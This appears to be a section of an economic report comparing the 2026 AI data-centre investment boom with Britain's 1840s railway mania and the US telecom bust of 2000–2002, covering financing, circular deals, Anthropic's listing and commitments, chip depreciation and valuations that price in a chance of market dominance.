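Once carriers could no longer raise money easily, one carrier's failure hurt the others. In the week that Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001, the bonds of Williams Communications, another carrier, fell from $58 to $43. In GlobalCapital's *No Rally In Sight For Downtrodden Telecom Sector*, the bond analyst Glenn Reynolds called it "a classic credit crunch". *Hanging up on CLECs* (Meyer, 2001) reported that month that money for new local carriers had dried up. Suppliers were no longer well placed to step in. Lucent, which had financed Winstar, wrote off about $700 million of its loans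 to customers within nine months.

Investment in telecommunications fell quickly. Gabriel (2002), in *Telecommunications Sector, Bruised and Battered, Looks to a Brighter Future*, reports that new orders for communications equipment fell 73%, from a peak of $13.3 billion in June 2000 to $3.6 billion in September 2001. Capacity use at equipment factories fell from 87% to about 55%. In June 2002, most analysts did not expect carriers to raise their capital budgets again until 2003.

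Telecom shareholders, unlike railway shareholders, owed their companies no further payments on their shares. When investors lost confidence, both shareholders and bond buyers could stop providing money.

### Bandwidth became too cheap to pay for the networks

Long-distance carriers leased capacity to other companies by the circuit. Prices for circuits between major American and European cities fell by about 70% a year for three years, according to InternetNews' *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?*, which draws on data from the research firm TeleGeography. A fast circuit between New York and Los Angeles cost $1.8 million a year in early 2000 and less than $150,000 two years later.

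Many carriers had built price cuts of more than 10% a year into their business plans, but few foresaw a race to the bottom (Beckert, 2002, *Bandwidth price collapse*). Once a cable is working, another customer costs very little to serve. A carrier with spare capacity and debts to pay therefore gains from almost any price above that cost, and its competitors have to match that price.

Their traffic forecasts made the price cuts look affordable. If traffic doubles in a year and the price falls by 70%, revenue falls by 40%. If traffic had instead doubled every 100 days, as carriers claimed, it would have grown 12.5-fold, and the same price cut would have left revenue nearly four times higher. (This is a rough guide, because carriers also sold other services and not all traffic travelled on leased circuits.)

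Investment was still growing when prices began to fall in about 1999, so falling prices alone did not persuade companies to stop investing. They mattered once it became clear that traffic would not grow enough to offset them. A House Financial Services Committee document describes this sequence at Global Crossing, which built a worldwide fibre network. Demand was too weak to fill the industry's capacity, prices plummeted in 2000 and 2001, and the company could no longer support its debts.

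### WorldCom came afterwards

WorldCom, the parent of UUNET, disclosed in June 2002 that it had overstated its profits by billions of dollars, and it filed for bankruptcy in July. Equipment orders had peaked two years earlier, and Winstar had been bankrupt for more than a year.

Michael Powell, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission, the industry's regulator, gave the Senate the same order of events that month in *Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace* (Powell, 2002). In his account, demand fell short, price wars followed, companies began to fail, and some of the others turned to fraud to hide their problems. Powell had some motive to treat fraud as a symptom, since his agency had overseen the industry throughout, but the dates of the orders and bankruptcies support his account.

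Fraud may still have prolonged the boom. Powell said that some companies had inflated their revenue growth, and competitors reading their accounts would have concluded that demand was growing. Hidden fraud would then have helped cause the overbuilding, even though its exposure did not cause the crash.

| Possible cause | British railways | American telecoms |
|---|---|---|
| Dearer credit | October–November 1845, after shares peaked; building continued after the 1847 panic, at a slower pace | June 1999–May 2000, just before orders peaked; rate cuts in 2001 did not revive them |
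| Demands for further cash | Heaviest in 1846–1848; shares held steady in 1846 | No calls on shareholders, but new carriers needed fresh money and lost access to it in late 2000 |
| Revenue below forecast | Dividends fell from mid-1847, after investors had begun to expect it | Earnings disappointed in the second half of 2000, as funding closed |
| Exposed fraud | 1849, two years after spending peaked | June 2002, two years after orders peaked |
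| Capacity that pushed down prices | Fares fell during the 1840s as the network tripled | Prices fell from about 1999, before investment turned |

The underlying weakness in both manias was that companies built more capacity than the available revenue could support. More expensive credit could plausibly have triggered the telecoms collapse, but it is unlikely to have triggered the railway one. Even for telecoms, we can't separate its effect from everything else that changed. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) argue in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* that the episode makes sense only in the context of new technology and regulation, which had made forecasts of the market highly uncertain.

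### The American railway failures of 1873

In 1873 the failure of one bank stopped railway construction. Jay Cooke & Company had agreed to sell bonds for the Northern Pacific, a railway planned from the Great Lakes to the Pacific through sparsely populated country with little traffic. The bank could not sell enough of the bonds, lent the railway its own money, and closed on 18 September. A panic followed, and the New York Stock Exchange shut for ten days.

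The Northern Pacific's track had reached Bismarck, in what is now North Dakota, and went no further for several years. The company finished the line in 1883. Nationwide, annual railway construction fell from more than 7,000 miles at its early-1870s peak to under 2,000 in 1875.

The halt in Northern Pacific construction looks more like the telecom bust than the end of the British railway mania, even though the Northern Pacific was also a railway. It paid for construction by selling bonds as it built, so work stopped when the sales did. The bonds were hard to sell because the railway's prospects were weak, and construction stopped when it did because the bank failed.

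The order of events was different for fraud, which came to light before the panic. In 1872 newspapers revealed that insiders at another railway, the Union Pacific, had overpaid their own construction company, Crédit Mobilier, and sold its shares cheaply to congressmen. The scandal may have made investors warier, but the Union Pacific had finished its main line in 1869, and the panic came a year after the scandal.

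### What stopped the rivalry?

British railways mostly stopped fighting each other by merging. The *Railway Times*, a trade newspaper, listed 64 railways at the start of 1843, and mergers had reduced these to 25 companies by the end of 1850. The largest, the London and North Western, combined several major lines and had more paid-up capital than the Bank of England.

Mergers did not always protect shareholders. Some large companies took over smaller ones by promising their owners a fixed dividend in return for long-term use of the line. When traffic was lower than expected, the large company had to pay the rest of the dividend out of its other profits.

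Loss of funding ended the race for new railway routes in the late 1840s, but another mania followed in the 1860s, even though investors had the 1840s to learn from. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) describes how this second mania added about as much track as the first, helped by opaque accounting and looser regulation.

In telecoms, funding stopped first, and bankruptcies and cutbacks followed. Lightwave's *Long-haul bandwidth prices stabilising* reports that prices on the busy New York–London route began to rise slightly in April 2002, partly because some of the most aggressive carriers were competing on fewer routes. Mergers came later. Verizon, which grew out of the old local monopolies, bought what remained of WorldCom in 2006.

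Regulators did not force an end to the rivalry in either industry. Powell's agency had not restrained the building before the crash, and afterward it was willing to accept less competition. Powell told the Senate in 2002 that some mergers might be necessary and would not always harm customers.

### Who got the assets?

Most of Britain's railways stayed with the companies that built them, and ordinary shareholders took the loss. Dividends on railway shares did not come near their 1847 peak in the following two decades. Bondholders and holders of preference shares, who were entitled to payment first, almost always did well. In the United States, the Northern Pacific's bondholders became shareholders when the company reorganised in 1875.

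Telecom assets sold at much lower prices. According to Caslon, private investors bought Iridium out of bankruptcy for $25 million after its backers had put in about $6 billion, which is less than half a cent per dollar invested. A buyer who pays so little can profit from a network that lost money for its original backers.

Customers did not always benefit from these sales. In 2001, AT&T bought some assets of NorthPoint, a bankrupt internet carrier, but did not take on its customers. An analyst in Institutional Investor's *a necessary evil* estimates that about 90,000 businesses lost their connections. Later failures were more orderly. Powell said that in 23 bankruptcies since November 2001, the regulator had avoided all but the most minor disruptions. But half a million American telecom workers had lost their jobs. Gabriel also reports a concern that the surviving companies, which used older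 technology, would slow change.

In the long run, users of both networks gained from lower prices, and rail passengers from much faster journeys. It is harder to show that the manias were worthwhile, because Britain might have got its railways anyway, with less waste. In *Are bubbles good, actually?*, Harford (2025) put the optimistic view to three historians of bubbles, Quinn, Turner and Odlyzko, who were less positive. However, Odlyzko (2016) argues that central planning in the 1840s would probably have produced an even less efficient network, because few experts then understood what railways would do for the economy.

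### Did anyone agree to stop?

None of these three manias ended because companies agreed to stop building, and none ended because of a safety failure.

Railway safety worried the British public in the 1840s, and many people called for better management. But Odlyzko finds that people kept travelling by rail, which was already far safer than the stagecoach. Each accident mainly harmed the passengers and staff involved, so it gave other companies little reason to halt construction.

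Campbell and Turner concluded that colluding instead of expanding would have been risky for the established railways, because new companies kept arriving and would have had an incentive to compete once their lines opened. Two established companies, the Midland Counties and the Birmingham and Derby, had already fought a damaging price war, which they ended by merging.

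## How does the AI build-out compare in size, financing and use?

As a share of GDP, the AI build-out of 2026 is about twice as large as the American telecom boom at its peak and about a third as large as Britain's railway mania. Very profitable companies have covered most of the cost from their own earnings, although their borrowing is growing quickly. Computing power is also scarce, whereas most of the fibre in the ground in 2002 was unused. Overinvestment is still possible, because companies have only a few years to earn back the price of a chip.

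### How much are companies spending?

Most of the money comes from hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts more than $210 billion of capital expenditure by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. Their forecasts for the full year have risen since January:

| Company | Forecast in January 2026 | Forecast in October 2026 |
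|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | At least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Wachter and Wachter put 2025 spending at $380 billion for five companies rather than four, so spending has roughly doubled in a year. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion in October, but it blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies.

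The companies expect to spend even more in 2027. On their third-quarter earnings calls, Amazon's executives said it would spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet's said spending would "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' combined spending will probably reach a trillion dollars.

US GDP is about $32 trillion, which allows a rough comparison with the earlier manias:

| Boom | Year | Capital expenditure as a share of GDP |
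|---|---|---|
| British railways | 1847 | 7.3% |
| American telecom services | 2000 | 1.2% |
| AI, five companies | 2025 | 1.2% |
| AI, four companies | 2026 (forecast) | 2.3% |
| AI, four companies | 2027 (if they spend $1 trillion) | About 3% |

The AI rows somewhat overstate the American build-out, because these companies also build abroad and not everything they buy is for AI. For example, of the $79 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, about $51 billion went to its cloud business. But the rows leave out smaller cloud companies and data centres that hyperscalers rent.

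The gap with the railways is wider if we add up several years of spending. The hyperscalers' spending in 2025 and 2026 comes to about 3.5% of one year's GDP, while British railway companies spent more than a quarter of one year's GDP between 1845 and 1850.

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, have published much lower figures for AI. *Financing the AI boom*, a January bulletin (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), puts the investment at about 1% of US GDP in mid-2025. *AI and the global economy*, a July update (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), gives 0.8%. Both figures cover only data centres and chip and electronics factories inside the United States. The January bulletin also estimates the cost of data-centre equipment by assuming it is three times the cost of the building.

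On that measure, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees judged the AI boom to be about as large as the American shale-oil boom of the 2010s and half as large as the rise in technology investment in the 1990s. Japan's commercial property boom of the 1980s was over five times as large. But they used figures from mid-2025, and the hyperscalers have roughly doubled their spending since.

The same bulletin puts all American investment in information technology, including ordinary office computers and software, at 5% of GDP, above its peak in 2000. This is close to the broad measure that Doms used for the dot-com years. AI can therefore look small or enormous depending on whether someone quotes 0.8% or 5%.

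The BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), the first chapter of its annual report, compares AI with canals, railways and the dot-com boom by measuring investment in each as a multiple of its level just before the boom began. This is useful for judging how sharply investment rose, but it makes a small industry that triples its spending look the same as a large one that does.

### Who is paying?

Railway shareholders paid in instalments, and telecom carriers borrowed. Hyperscalers have mostly paid for data centres with profits from their existing businesses, such as advertising and online shopping. If a data centre funded this way earns less than expected, shareholders lose money but nobody defaults on a loan.

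These profits now barely cover the spending. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, at $62 billion for the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Free cash flow was negative in the third quarter at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon's was minus $42.4 billion for the past year.

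AI firms have turned to bonds to fill the gap, raising $243 billion in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023, according to the July BIS bulletin. That was about 8% of all bonds that non-financial companies issued in 2025. *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts AI's share at nearly half of investment-grade issuance by June 2026. The two figures probably cover different markets, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth in AI's share.

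Private credit, meaning loans that investment funds negotiate directly with borrowers, is a second source. Funds had lent AI-related companies about $200 billion by 2025, up from almost nothing a decade earlier. (The category includes "big data" and cloud companies, so some of these borrowers have little to do with the current boom.)

Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees found that these funds charge AI companies about the same interest as other borrowers, 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark rate compared with 6.1. They conclude that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating the profits, but both groups could be right. A lender gets the same repayment whether a company does well or spectacularly well, so a small chance of an enormous profit raises the share price without making the loan any safer.

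Hyperscalers also keep some borrowing off their balance sheets. The BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a separate company builds and owns the data centre. The hyperscaler takes a minority stake and signs a long lease. Private credit funds and other investors lend most of the money, and the rent repays them. The BIS calls this "shadow borrowing" because the hyperscaler has promised years of debt-like payments that mostly don't appear as debt in its accounts.

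Meta has used this kind of arrangement for data centres in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. It is putting in 20%, or about $8 billion, and will start paying rent in 2028 and 2029. Some leases in the industry let the tenant leave early, which protects the hyperscaler but could leave lenders with a half-empty data centre when no other tenant wants the space.

### A circular deal, step by step

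Circular financing, which tied Lucent to Winstar in the telecom boom, is common in AI. Usually a chip maker or cloud company buys shares in an AI developer that has promised to buy its products. *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives the terms of one such deal, between Microsoft, the chip maker Nvidia and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

1. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.
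2. In February 2026 part of this investment arrived, as a portion of a $30 billion funding round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion.
3. As Anthropic uses Azure, it pays Microsoft, which reports the payments as cloud revenue.
4. Microsoft buys Nvidia chips to serve its cloud customers, so some of the money returns to Nvidia as chip sales.
5. In November 2026 Microsoft and Nvidia both bought more Anthropic shares when the company listed on the stock market. By then Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft had grown to $44.9 billion.

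The deal helped all three companies report growth, and an investor who added up their announcements would count some dollars more than once. But Microsoft and Nvidia had agreed to invest at most $15 billion in Anthropic, half of what Anthropic had promised to spend on Azure. The rest had to come from customers or other investors.

Unlike Lucent, which lent money to its customers, Microsoft and Nvidia bought shares in Anthropic, so a bad year at Anthropic would not trigger a default. If Anthropic failed, though, they would lose both their investment and a large customer, as Lucent did.

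Since the November 2025 deal, Anthropic has raised far more from outside investors than from its suppliers. It received about $117.6 billion from its listing and a concurrent private share sale, of which seven technology companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, provided $26 billion, or 22%. Anthropic therefore depends much less on its suppliers' money than the November deal might suggest. We can't assume the same of other developers. The BIS annual report says that circular deals make up a sizeable share of the sector's financing and expected revenue, and that companies disclose the terms of these deals poorly.

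### Anthropic's listing and its commitments

The best evidence on whether an AI developer can pay its bills comes from the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and its later amendments. Press reports of these filings disagree on two important figures.

Sources give different totals for Anthropic's listing because they date from different stages of the sale. *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives $107.3 billion, the total when Anthropic had just set the price at $83 a share. At that point, Anthropic and its co-founders were selling 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, and the suppliers were buying $26 billion more. The banks handling the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares for $12.2 billion, which brought the final total to $119.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). About $2 billion of that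 went to existing shareholders who sold, and Anthropic received the other $117.6 billion, before fees.

The other is how much computing power Anthropic has promised to buy. The total grew between filings, and reporters also counted different things:

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About $800 billion | Computing commitments in the October prospectus |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase and lease commitments in the amendment of 2 November |
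| $900.9 billion | The same, in the amendment of 10 November |
| $451.6 billion | The part of the $900.9 billion that falls before the end of 2030 |
| $276.2 billion | The minimum owed to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |
| $70.7 billion | The part of the $900.9 billion due in the year after 30 September 2026 |

The first figure comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the 10 November figures, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) adds up the minimums.

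The best single total for Anthropic's commitments is $900.9 billion, but not all of it is firm. About $213.8 billion of the earlier $895.4 billion total depends on unmet conditions or cancellable contracts, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). That leaves about $682 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments* (2026) mentions a further $150–175 billion of expected computing payments that the total excludes.

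A figure of about $518 billion has also circulated. It matches none of these totals and probably covers only some of the contracts or years. *Fortune* published two other figures in October, $441 billion and "up to $567 billion".

The announced total of a computing contract can be much larger than the amount a company must pay. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total in its headline, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, so at any time Anthropic is bound to pay for only about three months, or $3.75 billion.

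### Can Anthropic afford it?

Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.56 billion in the second and $16.96 billion in the third. Quarterly growth slowed from about 147% to 47%, which is still extremely fast.

At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue over four quarters would be $68 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion in commitments due over the coming year. The commitments then average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. To cover them, before paying its staff or anyone else, Anthropic would need revenue of about 1.7 times the third-quarter rate. That seems a modest target after its growth in 2026, but customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

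Anthropic also had $131 billion in cash, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the October prospectus, and the listing brings this to about $249 billion. With no revenue and no other costs, that would cover roughly the first two and a half years of the commitments. The weaker telecom carriers of 2001, by contrast, were at risk of running out of cash within months.

Profits are less certain. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, after it spent $5 billion on short-term computing contracts, as Rijo (2026) describes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. (It also reported a loss of about $80 billion for the first half of the year. Mowshowitz attributes this to an accounting rule, under which notes that convert into Anthropic shares became more costly as the shares rose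 in value.)

We can't make the same calculations for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, because it does not plan to list before 2027 and has not had to publish comparable accounts. Its latest reported target valuation is $1.25 trillion, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) describes as a reduction. Anthropic was valued at about $1.5 trillion when it listed. Since it was the first large AI developer to list, its finances may well be stronger than those of the companies that have not.

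### Are the chips in use?

Estimates of the share of American fibre in use after the crash range from 2.7% to 15%. This report has no equivalent figure for AI chips, but indirect evidence suggests a shortage.

Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October 2026 that "we still have demand that exceeds supply". Azure's revenue grew 48% over the year, and Google's cloud revenue more than doubled. Anthropic has $5 billion of short-term contracts, as we would expect if it couldn't get enough capacity through its long-term ones. According to the BIS annual report, electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment are also in short supply.

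Hood has an obvious interest in describing demand as strong, and so did the executives who said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Price evidence is harder to dismiss. While carriers were overbuilding, the price of a long-distance circuit fell by about 70% a year. By contrast, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues find that American export prices for AI-related goods rose markedly over two years, while prices for other goods fell or barely moved. However, these are equipment prices, and the hourly price of renting computing power would be a closer match to the price of a circuit.

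The timing of the comparison also makes AI look better than it should. The figures for idle fibre come from 2002, two years after the telecoms boom peaked, while the AI boom is still under way. A fairer comparison would be with 1999, when companies were still laying much of the fibre and investors believed traffic would soon fill it. They had no reliable traffic figures, though, whereas investors today can read Anthropic's revenue in a regulatory filing.

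A shortage can also lead to a glut. The BIS report warns that companies may respond to scarcity by signing long contracts for future capacity, which they must pay for even if demand disappoints. If three companies competing for the same customers each reserve enough capacity to serve them, the shortage looks worse than it is until the capacity arrives.

A chip can be busy without a customer covering its cost. Developers use many of their chips to train new models, and investors may be paying for that. Meta told analysts in October that its Muse AI is very expensive to run. It expects to cut the computing cost more than tenfold within a year, which would help make Muse profitable once its revenue has grown. A tenfold saving would also leave nine out of ten of the chips that run Muse idle unless people used it much more.

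### Why chips lose value faster than track or cable

Alphabet spent about 65% of its third-quarter technical investment on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years. The rest went on data centres, whose parts it expects to last between seven and 40 years. Optical fibre and railway lines stay useful for far longer than six years.

Chips can last longer than six years, but newer chips make them obsolete. Suppose a new chip does three times as much work as an old one on the same electricity. Competition pushes down the price of computing until the old chip earns a third of what it used to, while its electricity bill stays the same. Once the bill is larger than the income, the owner does best to switch the chip off, even if it still works. If the data centre can't get more electricity, the owner may replace the chip sooner, because a new one could do more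 work with the same power.

Old chips have to compete with new ones, whereas better technology raised the capacity of fibre already in the ground.

This short life makes the spending harder to recover. If the four hyperscalers spend $730 billion in 2026 in the same proportions as Alphabet, and their data centres last 20 years on average, they need about $92 billion a year over the next six years, after paying for electricity and staff, just to get their money back. If the servers earn money for only three years, the figure is about $171 billion a year. Spending in 2027 would add to both figures.

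Someone who bought a bankrupt carrier's fibre in 2002 could use it for decades, but a buyer of second-hand AI chips would get only a few years from them. However, a glut of chips would disappear sooner, because companies could stop replacing them, whereas Britain's surplus railways were still there half a century later.

The shortage has probably extended the useful life of old chips so far. A six-year life is still an accounting assumption, and nobody yet knows how well the huge number of chips from 2025 and 2026 will hold their value. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees report that some investors already doubt the long-term value of the data centres backing large loans.

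### Boom, bubble or build-out?

Wang and Chen argue that we shouldn't ask this question about AI as a whole. They divide the industry into layers, including chips, cloud services, data centres, developers of large models and companies that build applications on top of them. They then propose five checks for each layer:

- how much of a company's business depends on AI
- whether its expected profits justify its price
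- whether the price has been rising explosively
- how much hype surrounds it, and how many new shares companies are issuing
- whether its revenue can pay back its capital expenditure

The second check compares the market price *P* with an estimate *F* of what the expected profits are worth. Wang and Chen call the gap, log *P* − log *F*, residual exuberance. If a share costs $150 and the estimate is $100, the gap is about 0.41. The estimate may have left out something valuable, such as a business the company has not yet started, so a gap doesn't prove a bubble. Wang and Chen therefore look for a gap that keeps growing while the other checks also give cause for concern.

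For the third check, they suggest statistical tests for prices that grow faster than any steady rate could explain. These tests can identify the price pattern of a bubble but can't show that investors are wrong.

As of May 2026, they judge AI to be a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They see the warning signs in highly valued private developers, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects. They think the largest listed suppliers are in a stronger position, and cite Nvidia's revenue of $81.6 billion in one quarter.

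Dividing the industry into layers is sensible, but the layers depend on each other more than Wang and Chen's verdict suggests. Nvidia's revenue is largely other companies' capital expenditure, so it is evidence of demand for chips but not of whether the chips will earn back their cost. American makers of communications equipment also had record orders just before the telecom bust. Wang and Chen present their tests as an illustrative design, so their verdict rests mostly on their reading of published evidence.

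Evidence since May has made one of the warning signs look less worrying. Private developers were among the most doubted companies, but Anthropic turned out to have fast-growing revenue and enough cash to cover years of commitments. That doesn't establish whether it is worth $1.5 trillion.

The case that companies are now overinvesting rests mainly on the hyperscalers. Their combined free cash flow has fallen by 70% in a year, and they plan to spend more. They also depend on a few large customers. Anthropic alone owes three of them at least $276 billion. Investors may be losing patience. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% the day after it reported that cloud revenue had more than doubled, though partly because growth in its search business had slowed.

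The companies leading the AI build-out are among the most profitable in history, they are selling all the capacity they can build, and their spending is a much smaller share of the economy than the railways' was. If demand keeps growing as it did in 2026, today's spending could prove too low. On the evidence so far, they have not overbuilt as telecom carriers had by 2002. It is much less clear that they will recover their spending, because that depends on revenue several years from now.

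The companies building AI data centres would find it hard to stop quickly. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its expected capital expenditure for 2026. Not all of these are for data centres, and Alphabet may be able to renegotiate some. But if demand weakened, new capacity could keep arriving for some time, as it did on Britain's railways after 1847.

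## Are investors paying for a small chance of dominance, and does that speed up the race?

Investors are probably paying something for the chance that one company will dominate AI, but nobody can tell how much from share prices alone. Anthropic's valuation would also make sense if investors expect it to become one of several very large AI companies. The case that investors' money speeds up development is stronger, because developers use it to train models they could not yet afford from their own profits.

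### How a price can include a bet on dominance

We can split a company's value into two parts:

value = *B* + *p* × *D*

*B* is what the company is worth as a business that shares its market with others. *D* is how much more it would be worth today if it were certain to dominate, and *p* is the probability that it will.

The following numbers are only an illustration. Anthropic listed at about $1.5 trillion. If its ordinary business is worth $0.9 trillion, investors are paying the other $0.6 trillion for a chance of dominance. If dominance would add $12 trillion, the price implies a 5% chance of it (0.6 ÷ 12). In the other 95% of cases, shareholders end up with a business worth 40% less than they paid.

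The estimate of *p* depends heavily on *B*, the value of the ordinary business. If *B* is $1.2 trillion, *p* falls by half to 2.5%. If *B* is $1.5 trillion, investors are paying nothing for dominance.

We also can't separate *p* from *D*, because the price depends only on their product. A 5% chance of $12 trillion, a 1% chance of $60 trillion and a 50% chance of $1.2 trillion all add $0.6 trillion to the price. Separating them would take a different kind of bet, such as one that pays a fixed $100 if Anthropic comes to dominate. If people paid $5 for it, they would be putting the chance at about 5%, however much they thought dominance was worth.

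Since only one company can dominate, adding up the chances implied by several companies' prices gives a weak check on whether any are overpriced. If three companies' prices each included $0.6 trillion for the same $12 trillion prize, investors would be giving each a 5% chance of winning it, or 15% in total. That could be right, but if the total were more than 100%, at least one company would be overpriced.

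### Could ordinary growth justify Anthropic's price?

*Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026), a June 2026 research note for the data firm PitchBook, calculates what the company would have to earn to justify its valuation at the time, $965 billion. Investors who want a 12% annual return and expect slow growth after 2030 would need it to produce $120–135 billion of free cash flow in 2030. If Anthropic keeps 30–35% of its revenue as free cash flow, it would need revenue of $345–450 billion that year.

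The listing price was about 55% higher, so on the same assumptions it would require roughly $535–700 billion of revenue in 2030, eight to ten times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Rolfes thought no software company had sustained even the slower growth required by the June price.

Rolfes also valued Anthropic under three scenarios. If we use each as an estimate of *B*, and again assume that dominance would add $12 trillion, the $1.5 trillion price implies very different chances:

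| Scenario | Revenue in 2030 | Value of the company | Implied chance of dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | $150–200 billion | $180–290 billion | 10–11% |
| Base | $250–350 billion | $550–875 billion | 5–8% |
| Bull | $400–500 billion | $1.15–1.65 trillion | 0–3% |

Anthropic has done better since June than the base case assumed. Rolfes expected revenue of $35–44 billion in 2026, but it would reach about $50 billion even with no growth after the third quarter. Computing and infrastructure costs also fell from 160% of revenue in 2025 to 48% in the first half of 2026, according to the prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Both changes raise *B*, so the chance of dominance accounts for less of the price.

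Investors also seem to care a lot about the ordinary business. The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO* reports that when revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, Anthropic's executives briefed major investors to calm their concerns. One slower quarter should matter less to investors paying mainly for a distant chance of dominance, although they might take it as a sign that the chance had shrunk.

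Pejic (2026) points out in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* that the listing fell short of the $2 trillion many had expected. This is weaker evidence of restraint than it would be if the price had stayed there. By 1 December the shares had passed $110, up from about $82 a week earlier, which values Anthropic at roughly $2 trillion. Pejic credits the rise partly to Anthropic joining a large stock index, which leads funds that track the index to buy the shares whatever they think of the company. In the illustration above, *p* would have had to jump from 5% to 9% in a week to explain the rise, so the price much more likely moved for other reasons.

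Bets on dominance are clearest when a company has no ordinary business to value. Rolfes lists Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with no revenue, at $32 billion. If investors were paying only for its chance of dominance, and the prize were again $12 trillion, that valuation would imply a chance of about 1 in 375. But they might also expect a larger company to buy the start-up for its researchers, or expect it to build a good business without becoming dominant.

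Venture capital has always relied on a few huge successes. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) cites an estimate that 10% of venture investments produce 85% of the returns. The venture firm Sequoia put $12.5 million into Google in 1999, when Yahoo! and AltaVista already led the search market, and sold its stake for $4 billion in 2005. High prices for unproven companies are therefore normal in venture capital, but the amount invested in AI is unusually large.

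### Do executives think they could spend too little?

In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the best-known argument for spending heavily on AI. *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’* (Smith, 2025) quotes him as saying that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate" but that "the risk is higher on the other side". He argued that if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrived in three years and Meta had built for it to arrive in five, the company would be "out of position" on what he expects to be the most important technology in history.

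This is the same logic as the formula. Suppose that being late would cost Meta $2 trillion. Spending an extra $200 billion is then worthwhile if it removes a 10% chance of being late, even though the money would prove unnecessary nine times in ten.

Other executives reach a similar conclusion for more ordinary reasons, which a company could have without expecting to dominate anything. Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* records that in 2024 Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, called underinvesting a far greater risk than overinvesting. He argued that Alphabet could find other uses for any extra data centres. In October 2026 Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president, defended spending ahead of demand by saying that "by the time you need it, it's too late". According to Lake (2026), in *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*, Porat also said that Alphabet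 did not have enough capacity for its existing customers.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more worried about spending too much. In a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei imagined committing to buy $1 trillion of computing power a year from the end of 2027, assuming revenue would keep growing tenfold each year. If revenue then came in at $800 billion, he said, Anthropic would go bankrupt. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that the extra computing power would be worth having if a competitor was buying it. Amodei replied that there would be some gain, but the competitor might go bankrupt first.

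Meta can lose $200 billion and survive because it has a large advertising business. Anthropic couldn't have survived that loss in February, so the same belief about AI led it to a more cautious plan. Even so, Amodei said Anthropic was buying about as much computing power as the biggest companies in the industry.

Shareholders have been less keen on the spending than executives. In July 2026 Alphabet raised its forecast for the year's capital expenditure, and its shares fell by more than 6% the next day. In October Meta raised the low end of its forecast, and its shares were down 3% by the next morning. *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat* (Moadel, 2026) attributes that drop to the spending.

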